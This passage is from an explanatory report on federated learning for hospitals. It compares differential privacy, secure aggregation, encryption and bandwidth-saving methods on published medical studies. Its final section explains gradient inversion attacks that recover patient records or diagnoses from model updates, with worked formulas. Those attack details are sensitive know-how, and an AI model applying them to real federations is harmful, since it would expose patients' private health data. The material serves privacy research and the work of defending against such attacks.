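| One of 10 hospitals | 10 | 531$C$ |
| One of 5,000 phone users | 5,000 | 1.1$C$ |
| One of 10,000 patients in those 10 hospitals | 10,000 | 0.5$C$ |

The average update is never longer than $C$. Random noise does less harm than its length suggests because it partly cancels over many rounds, but training still fails when the noise is hundreds of times longer than the average update.

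Phones also have the advantage that the server can pick a random few of them each round. Nobody can then be sure that a given phone took part, and this uncertainty lowers ε. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) points out that hospitals usually lose this benefit because all of them take part in every round. A guarantee that a hospital's presence makes almost no difference to the model also conflicts with the hospital's reason for joining. It joins so that its patients will influence the model, and in a group of ten it supplies perhaps a tenth of the data.

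The same paper therefore proposes protecting individual records, with each hospital choosing its own ε. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (2024) lets ε vary from record to record. Protecting a record is the same as protecting a patient only if each patient has one record. For a patient with five scans in the data, the bound on ε is five times as large.

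### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

The three hospitals from the federated averaging example can illustrate how the masks in secure aggregation cancel out. Weighted by number of cases, their changes to one model weight are 0.024, −0.006 and 0.020, or 24, −6 and 20 in thousandths. All arithmetic here wraps round at 1,000, so adding 1 to 999 gives 0.

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number: 417 for A and B, 852 for A and C, and 306 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it.

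| Hospital | Own value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | +417 +852 | 293 |
| B | −6 | −417 +306 | 883 |
| C | 20 | −852 −306 | 862 |

The server adds 293, 883 and 862 to get 2,038, which wraps round to 38. That is a change of 0.038, so the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.538, as it did without masks. But A's 293 could have come from any value, so the server can learn nothing from it alone. A real system does this for every weight and draws new masks in every round. Each pair can generate its masks from a shared random seed, so the messages hardly grow.

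If hospital C goes offline after A and B have sent their numbers, its masks do not cancel, and the server gets 176 instead of the true sum, 18. Practical protocols let the remaining sites reconstruct the missing masks. The scheme also fails if enough participants collude. If B and C both tell the server their masks, it can subtract 417 and 852 from 293 and recover A's 24.

### Homomorphic encryption and the size of a ciphertext

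*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two methods on Swedish health records. The researchers used ten variables, such as age and medication, to predict which of 660,427 people with no earlier cardiovascular disease would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. About 42,000 did. The researchers divided one national dataset among four counties and sent the parts to separate machines, some of them at other companies, so the network was real even though the records had started out in one place.

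The models were a logistic regression with 11 weights and a small neural network with 66. Encryption had little effect on accuracy. The neural network's AUC was 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without, and the logistic regression's was 0.664 and 0.663, respectively.

Encryption made the neural network's update some 20,000 times larger. Its 66 weights take up 264 bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers, but the encrypted update was about 5.4 MB. Much of this increase comes from the encryption scheme, CKKS, which packs numbers into large blocks. With Sharma and colleagues' settings, a block should take up roughly 200 kB whether it holds one number or its maximum of 4,096. The increase is proportionally smaller for large models because they fill their blocks. An update of 1.2 million weights would need 293 blocks, or about 60 MB instead of 4.8 MB, a 12-fold increase. The paper also reports a size of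 1.8 kB for the encrypted logistic regression, which is hard to explain given the fixed block size.

Training the neural network took 17 hours 42 minutes with encryption and 10 hours 29 minutes without. Encrypting and decrypting took about 0.02 seconds per round, so they can't account for most of the difference. The version with noise, which did not use this encryption, took almost as long, at 17 hours 25 minutes. All versions of the logistic regression took about 19 minutes.

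In this design the hospitals hold the decryption key, so a hospital that obtained another's encrypted update could read it. Splitting the key so that several hospitals must cooperate to decrypt anything prevents any one hospital from doing this alone.

A larger limit of both secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption is that they deliver the exact sum of the hospitals' updates. If only hospital C treats a certain rare disease, the entries related to that disease come almost entirely from C's patients, and adding zeros from A and B does not hide them. Neither method changes what the finished model has memorised. Sharma and colleagues prefer encryption because it reduced accuracy less than noise did, but encryption does not replace noise, which limits what the sum and the finished model reveal about patients.

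### How much accuracy noise has cost

The Swedish results with noise look bad. Sensitivity here is the share of people who went on to have a heart attack or heart failure whom the model had flagged:

| Training | AUC, neural network | Sensitivity, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | Sensitivity, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records pooled | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
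| Federated, no protection | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated, encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |
| Federated, noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |

With privacy protection, the neural network's AUC fell by only 0.023, but it found just 79 of every 1,000 future cases, down from 184 without protection, and raised just as many false alarms. The logistic regression found 18 of every 1,000, down from 204. Its false alarms nearly disappeared too, so it had largely stopped flagging anyone. A lower threshold would recover some of the lost cases.

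These losses came with very little privacy protection. Sharma and colleagues set ε to 1 for the neural network and to 10,000 for the logistic regression, and did not report a total ε over the 250 rounds. For the logistic regression, the resulting bound of $e^{10{,}000}$ is too large to rule anything out. They also could have clipped each person's contribution but instead clipped each county's whole update, so the noise acted at the scale of a county.

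Protecting individual patients would have needed much less noise. Training used each patient's record 5,000 times, in batches of 20,000 people at the smaller sites. For a total ε of 1, σ would have to be about 340. Averaged over a batch, the noise would have a length of about 6% of $C$ for the 11-weight model and 14% for the 66-weight model, and much of it would cancel over thousands of steps.

Noise that protects whole hospitals has also been tested on a large model. In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 33 million parameters to outline brain tumours. They simulated a federation using MRI scans of 1,251 patients from 33 institutions, with 4 to 171 patients each. Six institutions took part in each of 20 rounds. The server clipped their updates, gave more weight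 to those close to the average, and added noise once to the combined update. Adding noise centrally requires a server that everyone trusts, but if the six sites had each added the full amount themselves, the noise in the sum would have been about 2.4 times as large.

The paper is inconsistent about which tumour region each score belongs to, so the regions have numbers here:

| Dice score | No noise | ε = 10 per round | ε = 1 per round |
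|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.636 |
| Region 2 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.531 |
| Region 3 | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.527 |

With ε = 10 per round, the noise did no visible harm to the scores, but it guarantees very little privacy, because the total ε over 20 rounds is 200 by simple addition and about 80 by the tighter calculation. With ε = 1, the scores for the three regions fell by 3, 15 and 26 points. Khan and colleagues describe the loss as 10 to 15 points and compare it to the disagreement between human experts, but that description doesn't fit the 26-point loss in the third region.

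Even the stricter setting doesn't give a firm guarantee. The noise has to be scaled to the largest change one institution could cause. Khan and colleagues prove that this change is at most $4C$, but they set the noise using a smaller estimate from a simulated case. With their $C$ of 100, the proved bound would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,900 on every weight. Weights in such networks are usually well below 1, so the experiment almost certainly used far less noise. The totals also cover only one of the model's many blocks of weights.

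The most encouraging result comes from a small model that protected individual patients. In *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated eight published health studies, with between 159 and 53,423 records each. They mostly treated each patient as a separate site, so protecting a site meant protecting one person. On the largest dataset, hospital admissions in Boston, federated training without noise predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.777, against 0.780 for pooled data. Most of the other federated results were also close to the originals. One exception was a tuberculosis study, in which the estimated effect of HIV fell from 1.16 to 0.15 when they grouped patients by treatment centre, which they attributed to a poorly determined model.

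In a study that predicted survival in 299 people with heart failure from about a dozen variables, researchers added noise to protect privacy. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.83 with ε = 0.165, a strong privacy guarantee. It was also 0.83 when each patient's device added its own noise, at ε = 1.36 per round. The confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.84 is for an average over 100 random splits of the same 299 people, so it doesn't show how well the model would work on other patients.

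### Small hospitals and rare conditions

The most serious objection to noise is that it does the most damage where data are already scarce. Suppose a federation has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 have a common disease and 20 a rare one. After clipping, the first group can move the sum by up to 2,000$C$ and the second by up to 20$C$, but the noise is the same for both. Clipping makes this worse because a model tends to fit rare cases badly, so their gradients are long and are cut the most. Small hospitals have a similar problem if every site adds its own noise, since the average from a hospital with 1,000 cases is six times as noisy as the average from one with 6,000. The Swedish results fit this pattern, since only 6% of the people had an event and the noise mainly hurt the model's ability to find them.

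Supporters of formal guarantees can reply that much of this loss is avoidable. Hospitals can protect individual patients without trying to hide whole institutions. They can also train fewer weights, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights trained. The federation for predicting iron deficiency trains a classifier about a thousand times smaller than its full model, so it would need noise only about a thirtieth as long.

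Hospitals can also add less than the full noise at each site without having to trust the server. If ten hospitals each add noise with a tenth of the required variance and then use secure aggregation, the noise in the sum has exactly the required variance, and nobody sees the individual updates, which are less protected. This assumes that the hospitals don't collude, because nine of them could subtract their own noise and leave the tenth with too little.

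Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a model that depends heavily on one patient's record reveals something about that patient. Differential privacy still lets a model learn from groups. The bound for 20 patients together is 20 times the ε for one, so a model can pick up a pattern that 20 people share while hiding whether any one of them took part. For a disease with three known patients, no privacy setting lets a model learn from them and also hides them. Privacy budgets that vary by record would at least let those patients accept a weaker guarantee without weakening everyone else's.

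I find this reply convincing for small models and large groups of patients.

 For networks with millions of weights, the brain-tumour results give it little support so far.

### Whether updates and models are personal data

If updates count as personal data, EU data protection law applies to every message in a federation. According to TechDispatch, a joint paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish regulator, this depends on whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the sites exchange. The paper predicts that reconstruction will often be impossible, but recommends that the organisations responsible assess each system at the outset. It is a technical briefing and does not state the Supervisor's official policy.

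Whether an update is personal data can also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. However, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf has to assess the data from the hospital's position. If an update is personal data for the hospital, it is also personal data for a company that runs the server on the hospital's instructions, even if the company could not identify anyone.

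Under the EDPB's draft, sums can also be personal data if some technique can recover individuals from them, so secure aggregation alone does not ensure anonymity. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures, yet all the deployments that Kuo and colleagues heard about relied on contracts. The EDPB also expects the risk of re-identification to grow as techniques improve, so data that were once anonymous can become personal again.

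The EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that trained models are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in their weights. To call a model anonymous, its developer must show that the chance of extracting anyone's training data from either the weights or the model's answers is insignificant. The EDPB tells regulators to check whether the developer used effective techniques such as differential privacy, though no single measure is conclusive.

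One test in the 2026 draft is close to differential privacy. It checks whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his data by comparing what someone could infer from two releases, one made with his records and one without. If the inference works equally well in both cases, it is based on knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy sets a numerical limit, ε, on how much the two releases may differ, so a hospital with a small, properly calculated ε has direct evidence to offer a regulator.

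The rules may still change. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, but Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that much of the text in earlier EDPB drafts was kept after consultation. The European Commission has also proposed changing the definition of personal data. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to that approach in February 2026.

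## The case for saving bandwidth in other ways

Researchers who doubt that hospitals need smaller updates argue that computing an update usually takes a hospital far longer than sending it, so sending less saves little time. Where the connection does slow training, they prefer methods that keep entries that may matter for only a few patients.

### How long an update takes to send

Network speeds are in megabits per second and a byte is eight bits, so a 100 Mbit/s link carries 12.5 MB each second. If a site downloads a model of $S$ megabytes at $u$ Mbit/s and uploads an update of the same size at $v$ Mbit/s, one round takes about

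$$t = T + \frac{8S}{u} + \frac{8S}{v}$$

seconds. Here $T$ is the local training time at the slowest site, because the server has to wait for it.

Li, Milletari and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Federated Brain Tumour Segmentation*, give enough detail to fill in the formula. Their model had 1.2 million weights, or 4.8 MB. The slowest of 13 sites needed about 65 seconds for each pass through its scans and made two passes per round, for 131 seconds of training. At 100 Mbit/s, the download and upload would each take 0.4 seconds. Over 300 rounds, training would take almost 11 hours and the transfers about four minutes. Uploading at 1% density would save just under two of those minutes. Even with a processor ten times as fast, the transfers would take up less than 6% of each round.

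The table gives the time for one transfer in one direction. The encrypted size is based on the settings that Sharma and colleagues used for the Swedish health records.

| What the site sends | Size | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million weights | 4.8 MB | 4 s | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |
| The same weights, encrypted | 60 MB | 48 s | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| 18.9 million weights | 76 MB | 1 min | 6 s | 0.6 s |
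| 7 billion weights at 16 bits each | 14 GB | 3 h | 19 min | 2 min |

The third row shows the size of the model in *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a study of pancreatic cancer. *FedIHRAS*, a system for analysing radiology images, has larger messages, at 94.3 MB per site per round after fourfold compression. At 100 Mbit/s, each site would spend about six minutes sending its updates over all 47 rounds. Without compression it would spend about 24 minutes, still a small part of the 18.3 hours of total training time.

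### Timings from hospital networks

Measurements from working hospital networks are rare. Many medical studies report neither how long training took nor how much data the sites sent, according to *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, they trained a model to outline tissue in microscope slides at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a server in Darmstadt. The slides came from public datasets, but the networks and firewalls were real. Two hospitals had gigabit connections, and the third used wi-fi that sometimes slowed to 30 Mbit/s.

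On a set of 12 bowel cancer cases, a federated round took 69.6 seconds, while a single computer with all 12 cases needed 90.4 seconds for one pass. The round was faster because three hospitals worked in parallel. But the slowest hospital needed only 41.2 seconds per pass when it trained alone, so communication and other overheads presumably took up the remaining 28 seconds, or 41% of the round.

Babendererde and colleagues identify the wi-fi connection as the bottleneck, and a cable would be a simpler fix than a new training method. Networks of the type they trained usually have about 24 million weights, or nearly 100 MB, which takes 26 seconds to send at 30 Mbit/s and less than one second at 1 Gbit/s. The overhead also matters less when each hospital has more data. On a larger breast cancer dataset, a round took about 336 seconds on average, so the same 28 seconds of overhead would be only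 8% of it.

Connecting through a firewall can be harder than sending the data. *Navigating real-world challenges*, a case study of a pathology federation between the drug company Roche and University Hospital Zurich, reports that establishing a secure connection was the main difficulty in setting up the infrastructure. The hospital's standard network restricted traffic in both directions, so the team had to put its computer on a research network. This fits the interviews by Kuo, Yadav and Smith, in which few people named communication efficiency as a major challenge.

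### When the connection does slow training down

Very large models are the clearest exception. Over a 100 Mbit/s link, twenty rounds of training a model with 7 billion weights require more than 12 hours of transfers. If the model were encrypted with Sharma and colleagues' settings, it would grow to about 350 GB, and each transfer would take nearly eight hours.

A clinic with a poor connection can delay the other sites, since the server waits for the slowest one. The server's link can also fill up when many sites upload at once. If 50 sites each send 76 MB to a server with a gigabit connection, the uploads take at least 30 seconds in total. The cardiovascular review cites a test with 50 sites in which communication could take more than half the total training time.

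Communication can take up most of a round even with three sites. *Federated Privacy-Preserving Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Al-Karawi, Mohammedqasim and Yılmaz, 2026) simulated a federation to classify breast images. Each round took 39.4 seconds, including 26.4 for communication and 12.6 for local training. The reported data volume implies about 55 Mbit/s per site if all three sites communicated at once. The same transfers would take about 1.5 seconds over gigabit links. Whether bandwidth limits a federation therefore depends on its links and on how much training each site does between transfers, so hospitals should measure both before choosing a remedy.

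### Sending fewer bits per number

Quantisation keeps every entry of an update but sends each one less precisely. Most systems train with 32-bit numbers, so 16-bit numbers halve the message and 8-bit numbers cut it to a quarter. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If the entries of an update lie between −0.40 and 0.40, the site can space those values evenly across the range, about 0.003 apart, and round each entry to the nearest one, with an error of at most 0.0016. Some versions round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero.

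Quantising changes is safer than quantising full weights. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so if a weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5001 and the site sends the full weight, it rounds back to 0.5 and the change is lost. Sending the change itself, 0.0001, preserves it.

Al-Karawi and colleagues rounded full weights to 16 bits before sending them and lost almost no accuracy (90.76%, compared with 90.80% at 32 bits). But their reported saving can't be right. Halving the bits can save only 50%, yet they report that total traffic over 15 rounds fell by 85%, from 8.14 GB to 1.23 GB, which would require fewer than five bits per weight. With half the traffic, communication would take about 13 seconds per round, not the 4 seconds in the paper.

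Sending each number in fewer bits can lower accuracy on harder tasks. In *Communication-efficient federated learning via knowledge distillation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to find texts that mention drug side effects. They measured its F-score, which combines the share of such texts that the model finds with the share of the texts it flags that are correct. Sending 16-bit numbers lowered the score by 0.9 points out of 100, and sending 8-bit numbers lowered it by 2.7.

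For a model of 1.2 million weights, an 8-bit update is as large as a sparse one at 15% density, because the sparse update must also include the position of each weight it sends. Quantisation can shrink an update by at most a factor of 32, since each number needs at least one bit, whereas a density of 1% shrinks it by a factor of 60. For the moderate savings that most hospitals might want, quantisation has the advantage of still sending every weight to the server, including those that only a few patients affect.

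### Holding fewer rounds

Sites can also train longer before sending each update, and so need fewer rounds. Some small models need very few. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, which covers 21 hospitals, a logistic regression and a small neural network were stable after about five rounds.

Stopping training early also saves traffic. On the breast cancer slides, Babendererde and colleagues' model reached an average Dice score above 0.75 after three hours, and another 11 hours of training raised it only to 0.764. Stopping at three hours would have cut traffic by almost 80%, roughly as much as using 6-bit numbers would.

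The number of rounds a federation needs varies widely. Bakhtiari, Elkjaer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Clifti-GPT*, where they adapted a large pretrained model to recognise cell types from gene activity. They simulated the sites but divided the cells by their real origin, such as the study, patient or brain region. On three datasets, the federated model reached 90% of the pooled model's accuracy after one round. That is a modest standard, since if the pooled model were 85% accurate, the federated model would need only 76.5% accuracy to meet it. On two of the datasets, the federated model reached 99% of the pooled model's accuracy after two rounds. On the third, of pancreas cells, it needed 156 rounds to come within 1% of the pooled model.

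Training also took more rounds when more sites took part. Bakhtiari and colleagues divided one set of immune cells among 5, 10, 20 and 30 sites, and the model needed 19, 20, 38 and 186 rounds, respectively, to reach its best accuracy. Total traffic through the server would be nearly 60 times as large with 30 sites as with five.

More local training did not replace these rounds. One pass per round usually gave the best accuracy, and extra passes brought no notable improvement. Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien explain in *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024) that the sites' copies of the model drift apart when their data differ, which can harm convergence. This is a likely reason the extra passes did not help. Reducing the differences between the sites' data may help more. On a set of COVID-19 cells, Bakhtiari and colleagues' federated models were far less accurate than the pooled model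 after 20 rounds (0.69 against 0.85 in one comparison). After the researchers corrected for technical differences between laboratories, federated accuracy reached 0.93 in 61 rounds, close to that of pooled training.

The right amount of local training also depends on the task. In the federation between Roche and Zurich, five local passes worked as well as 20 for detecting immune cells and halved the training time. For outlining tumours, 20 passes gave an 8% higher average F-score than five. Hospitals therefore have to test this setting for each model, and the tests use bandwidth.

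### Training small adapters

For very large models, the most effective saving is to train only a small part. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights of a pretrained model and adds small trainable tables of numbers called adapters. If a layer's weights form a table $W$ with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $q$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. A layer of 1,024 by 1,024 has about 1.05 million weights, but with $r = 16$ its adapter has only 32,768, or 3% as many. The site still uses the whole layer to make predictions, but trains and sends only $A$ and $B$.

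Adapters can have a hundredth as many weights as the full model. For a model with 7 billion weights, sending only the adapters reduces each message from 14 GB to 140 MB and each transfer at 100 Mbit/s from 19 minutes to 11 seconds. Each hospital has to download the full model only once.

An adapter's small size limits what the model can learn, because $BA$ can combine only $r$ patterns of change. The server also introduces an error if it averages $A$ and $B$ separately. Suppose both are single numbers, equal to 1 at one hospital and 3 at another. The two changes are $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $3 \times 3 = 9$, which average 5, but multiplying the averages gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. This error grows as the hospitals' adapters differ more.

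Suresh, Keerthika and Nitesh Kumar (2025), in *A personalized communication efficient federated learning framework with low rank adaptation*, used adapters to classify blood cell images for leukaemia. They divided 3,242 images among ten simulated sites, each of which kept its own final layer. Communication fell by 88%. The larger of two image models had an average accuracy of 98.67%, compared with 99.38% when trained on pooled data. The smaller model reached only 78.54%, compared with 98.31% on pooled data, so adapters can fail badly when the frozen model is too weak.

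Even the larger model's accuracy of 98.67% is doubtful. The paper also reports an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.69 for this model. With these four classes, that accuracy should produce a kappa of about 0.98, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

### Learning through a small shared model

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's predictions. Wu and colleagues use it in FedKD, where each site keeps a large model private and shares a small one. Both models make a prediction for every training case, then learn from the correct answer and from each other's prediction. They learn less from each other when their predictions are poor. The site sends only the small model's update to the server, which averages the updates from all sites as usual. What the large models learn from local patients can therefore spread to other sites through the small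 model.

FedKD also compresses each update by treating it as a table and keeping only its main patterns. It keeps more patterns as training goes on because later updates contain more fine detail.

Wu and colleagues tested FedKD on the texts about side effects, which they divided among four simulated sites. The small model consisted of the first few layers of the large one:

| Method | Data per site | F-score |
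|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 GB | 60.6 |
| Full model, 16-bit numbers | 0.69 GB | 59.7 |
| Full model, 8-bit numbers | 0.34 GB | 57.9 |
| Four-layer model alone | 0.46 GB | 58.2 |
| FedKD, four layers | 0.12 GB | 60.7 |
| FedKD, two layers | 0.07 GB | 59.8 |

The paper's headline 94.89% saving in traffic came from the two-layer version, which scored slightly below the full model. The four-layer version matched the full model and saved 91%. Using four layers cut traffic to a third, and compression cut it almost fourfold again. Distillation recovered the accuracy lost by using only four layers.

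These scores are averages over the sites' large models, which differ from one another. Having separate models suits hospitals that want one adapted to their own patients. A group that wants to validate one shared clinical model would have to use the small one, which Wu and colleagues found slightly less accurate. Each site also has to train two models, so FedKD saves bandwidth but requires more computation.

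### Replacing rounds with a single exchange

Some calculations need only one round of communication. To find the average age of their patients, hospitals can each send one sum and one count. A neural network is harder to train this way because each step depends on the weights from the previous step, but other kinds of model can be computed from summaries. The cardiovascular review mentions FedSurF++, which trained a survival model across several centres in one round.

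Yan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning of Latent Patient Representations from Multi-Institutional EHRs*, propose such a method for patient records. It looks for groups of diagnoses that tend to occur together, called topics, and describes each patient as a mixture of them. Each hospital makes a table with a row for every diagnosis and a column for every patient. The steps are as follows:

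1. Each hospital sends the average frequency of every diagnosis, and the server combines these averages and returns the result.
2. Each hospital uses the combined frequencies to rescale its table, so that common diagnoses do not dominate, and sends a short summary of the table's main patterns.
3. The server combines the summaries, works out the topics and sends them back.
4. Each hospital calculates its own patients' mixtures, which stay on site.

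Each hospital uploads only twice in total. With 1,000 diagnoses and five topics, the two uploads together contain 6,000 numbers, or 24 kB at 32 bits per number. By comparison, sending a model of 1.2 million weights at 1% density takes 80 kB in every round.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to 7,057 stroke patients at four hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The resulting topics were closer to those from pooled records than any single hospital's topics were, and they separated groups of patients with different one-year survival. However, the test covered only one health system. Small hospitals also produce biased summaries, and the theory shows that averaging over more hospitals doesn't remove this bias. The frequencies may reveal rare diagnoses at a specialised hospital, and the method gives no formal privacy guarantee. Large updates usually come from training networks to read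 scans, which this method can't do.

### Combining these methods with sparse updates

Supporters of sparsification reply that hospitals don't have to choose, because they can also sparsify quantised updates or adapters. Kuo, Raje and colleagues (2024) tested this on adapters in *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, using a method called FLASC. The server sends only the largest adapter weights. Each site trains the whole adapter, including the weights that arrived as zero, and then uploads only the top-k changes.

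On four tasks with everyday images and text, FLASC matched ordinary adapters with 3 to 10 times less communication. Letting sites train every adapter weight was important. A method that chose a quarter of the weights after the first round and froze the rest never matched ordinary adapters, although its messages were just as sparse. On one text task with very uneven data, a sparsified large adapter also worked better than a smaller one with the same traffic. That supports the sparsifiers' reply, although none of the tasks was medical.

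However, the savings from sparsifying an update and from using fewer bits per value do not multiply. Cutting each value in the 80 kB sparse update from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the message by less than half, to 44 kB, because each value's position still takes 21 bits.

Sparsification also saves less time when the update is already small. A 140 MB set of adapters has 70 million 16-bit weights. If a site sends 25% of them, plus one bit for each of the 70 million to mark which ones it is sending, the message is 44 MB. At 100 Mbit/s, the upload takes 3.5 seconds instead of 11, a difference few hospitals would notice. At 10 Mbit/s, sparsification saves more than a minute per round, so a clinic with a poor connection could benefit from combining it with adapters.

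For well-connected hospitals, the case for sparse updates depends mainly on privacy. If leaving entries out of an update prevents an attacker from reconstructing a patient's scan, a hospital with a gigabit connection has a reason to leave them out even if this saves no time.

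## How patient data can be recovered from an update

A hospital with a fast connection benefits from sending less only if a full update reveals something about its patients. The update contains no patient records, but the hospital computes it from them. In the simplest case, anyone who sees the update can recover a record exactly by dividing some of its numbers by others.

### One patient and one division

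Models that work on tables of patient data often begin with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes in every variable. The neuron multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, together with one more trainable number called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise it outputs zero. For a patient with variables $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the total is

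$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p + b.$$

Let $c$ be the rate at which the model's error $L$ changes as $z$ rises. Raising $w_i$ slightly raises $z$ by $x_i$ times as much, while raising $b$ raises $z$ by the same amount. If the neuron is active and $c$ isn't zero, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b} = x_i.$$

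The attacker doesn't need to know $c$, because it cancels. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit this observation partly to Phong, Aono and colleagues, who criticised Shokri and Shmatikov's system in 2017.

A 72-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.4 and diabetes might be entered as 0.72, 1.4 and 1. If $c$ is −0.5, the gradients are −0.36, −0.70 and −0.50 for the three weights and −0.50 for the bias. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias gradient gives back 0.72, 1.4 and 1.

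Suppose the batch also contains a second patient, aged 40, with a creatinine level of 0.9, no diabetes and a $c$ of 0.3. The gradient adds the two patients together, and the division returns 1.2 for age (120 years), 2.15 for creatinine and 2.5 for diabetes. The attacker can tell that these values are wrong, because the age is implausible and the diabetes variable can only be 0 or 1. If the second patient's $c$ had been −0.3, the division would have returned a plausible age of 60 and creatinine level of 1.2, and only the diabetes value of 0.63 would have shown that the result was not a real patient's record.

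In general, the division returns

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j x_j}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where the sums run over the patients for whom the neuron is active. A layer may have a thousand neurons, and different patients activate different ones. If a neuron is active for just one patient in the batch, it reveals that patient's record exactly, however many others are in the batch.

### Searching for a scan that fits

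Networks that read scans usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights all over the image. Dividing their gradients doesn't simply return the scan, so most attacks on images search for it. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and compares that with the gradient the hospital sent. They then adjust the image to make the two more alike, and repeat this thousands of times. In symbols, the search looks for

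$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \mathrm{dist}\big(\nabla_w L(x, y),\, g\big) + \alpha R(x),$$

where $g$ is the observed gradient, $y$ is the label (such as a diagnosis) and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart two gradients are. $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this kind of search in 2019 and made it work on very small images. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, which let them reconstruct detailed photographs. That result made many people doubt that federated learning protects privacy, although the reconstruction relied on small batches and a single training step.

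Attackers can often work out the labels before they reconstruct the images, because the last layer's gradient depends strongly on the labels. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, inferred every label correctly in batches of 32 photographs and 92% of them in batches of 128. In a diagnostic model the labels are diagnoses, so a server could learn roughly how many patients in a batch had each disease without reconstructing any scans.

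Researchers disagree about whether only one batch of data can produce a given gradient. In *SoK*, a systematic review with new experiments, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that if a batch contains more values than the update has entries, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient. For greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels and a model of 1.2 million weights, this applies to batches of 24 or more scans. But the other batch may look nothing like scans, in which case an attacker can rule it out.

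Fan and colleagues argue that below that limit the answer is very probably unique, and that earlier attacks failed because their search methods were bad at finding it. Running the attacks for longer did not help. When they ran one of them on small images, it ended with a gradient difference of 0.15 to 0.2. Adding clearly visible noise to the true images changed the gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack had not come close to a match. If Fan and colleagues are right, some of the protection that hospitals seemed to have came from weak search methods, which other researchers can improve.

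### What makes recovery harder

Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind attacks from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the attacker has only what any server has, such as the model and the update. Level 1 adds general knowledge, such as that images are smooth. At level 2, the attacker has data similar to the site's, and at level 3, the attacker knows the site's training settings. Level 4 adds statistics from inside the network, and at level 5, the server tampers with the model. They consider only levels 0 and 1 easy to reach in practice.

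The middle of this ranking understates the risk for hospitals. Anyone can download public collections of chest X-rays, and whoever coordinates a medical federation may well have chosen the training settings.

**Batch size.** Larger batches make records harder to recover because the attacker has more unknowns to solve for and each record makes up a smaller share of the gradient. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reported that the attacks then known worked on batches of up to 100. Du and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 100 images and found that attacks worked well only when the batch had fewer than 30 images and the images were smaller than 64 by 64 pixels.

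Data is harder to recover from an update when the site takes several training steps before sending it. The server has the model that produced the first gradient, but each later gradient comes from a changed model that it never receives, and it gets only the total of all the steps. Du and colleagues tested two attacks on batches of four and eight small photographs. They used LPIPS to score how different each reconstruction looked from the original, where 0 means identical, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The scores were between 0.005 and 0.075 after one step and all above 0.11 after four. Knowing the site's batch size and other settings hardly helped the attacker.

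The cut-off of 0.1 is questionable because a score above it doesn't show that an image is safe. Fan and colleagues' reconstructions had an average score of 0.34, and volunteers still recognised a fifth of them. Those images were much larger, though, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

**Batch normalisation.** Many image networks contain layers that rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. They also keep running values of both, which they update after every batch:

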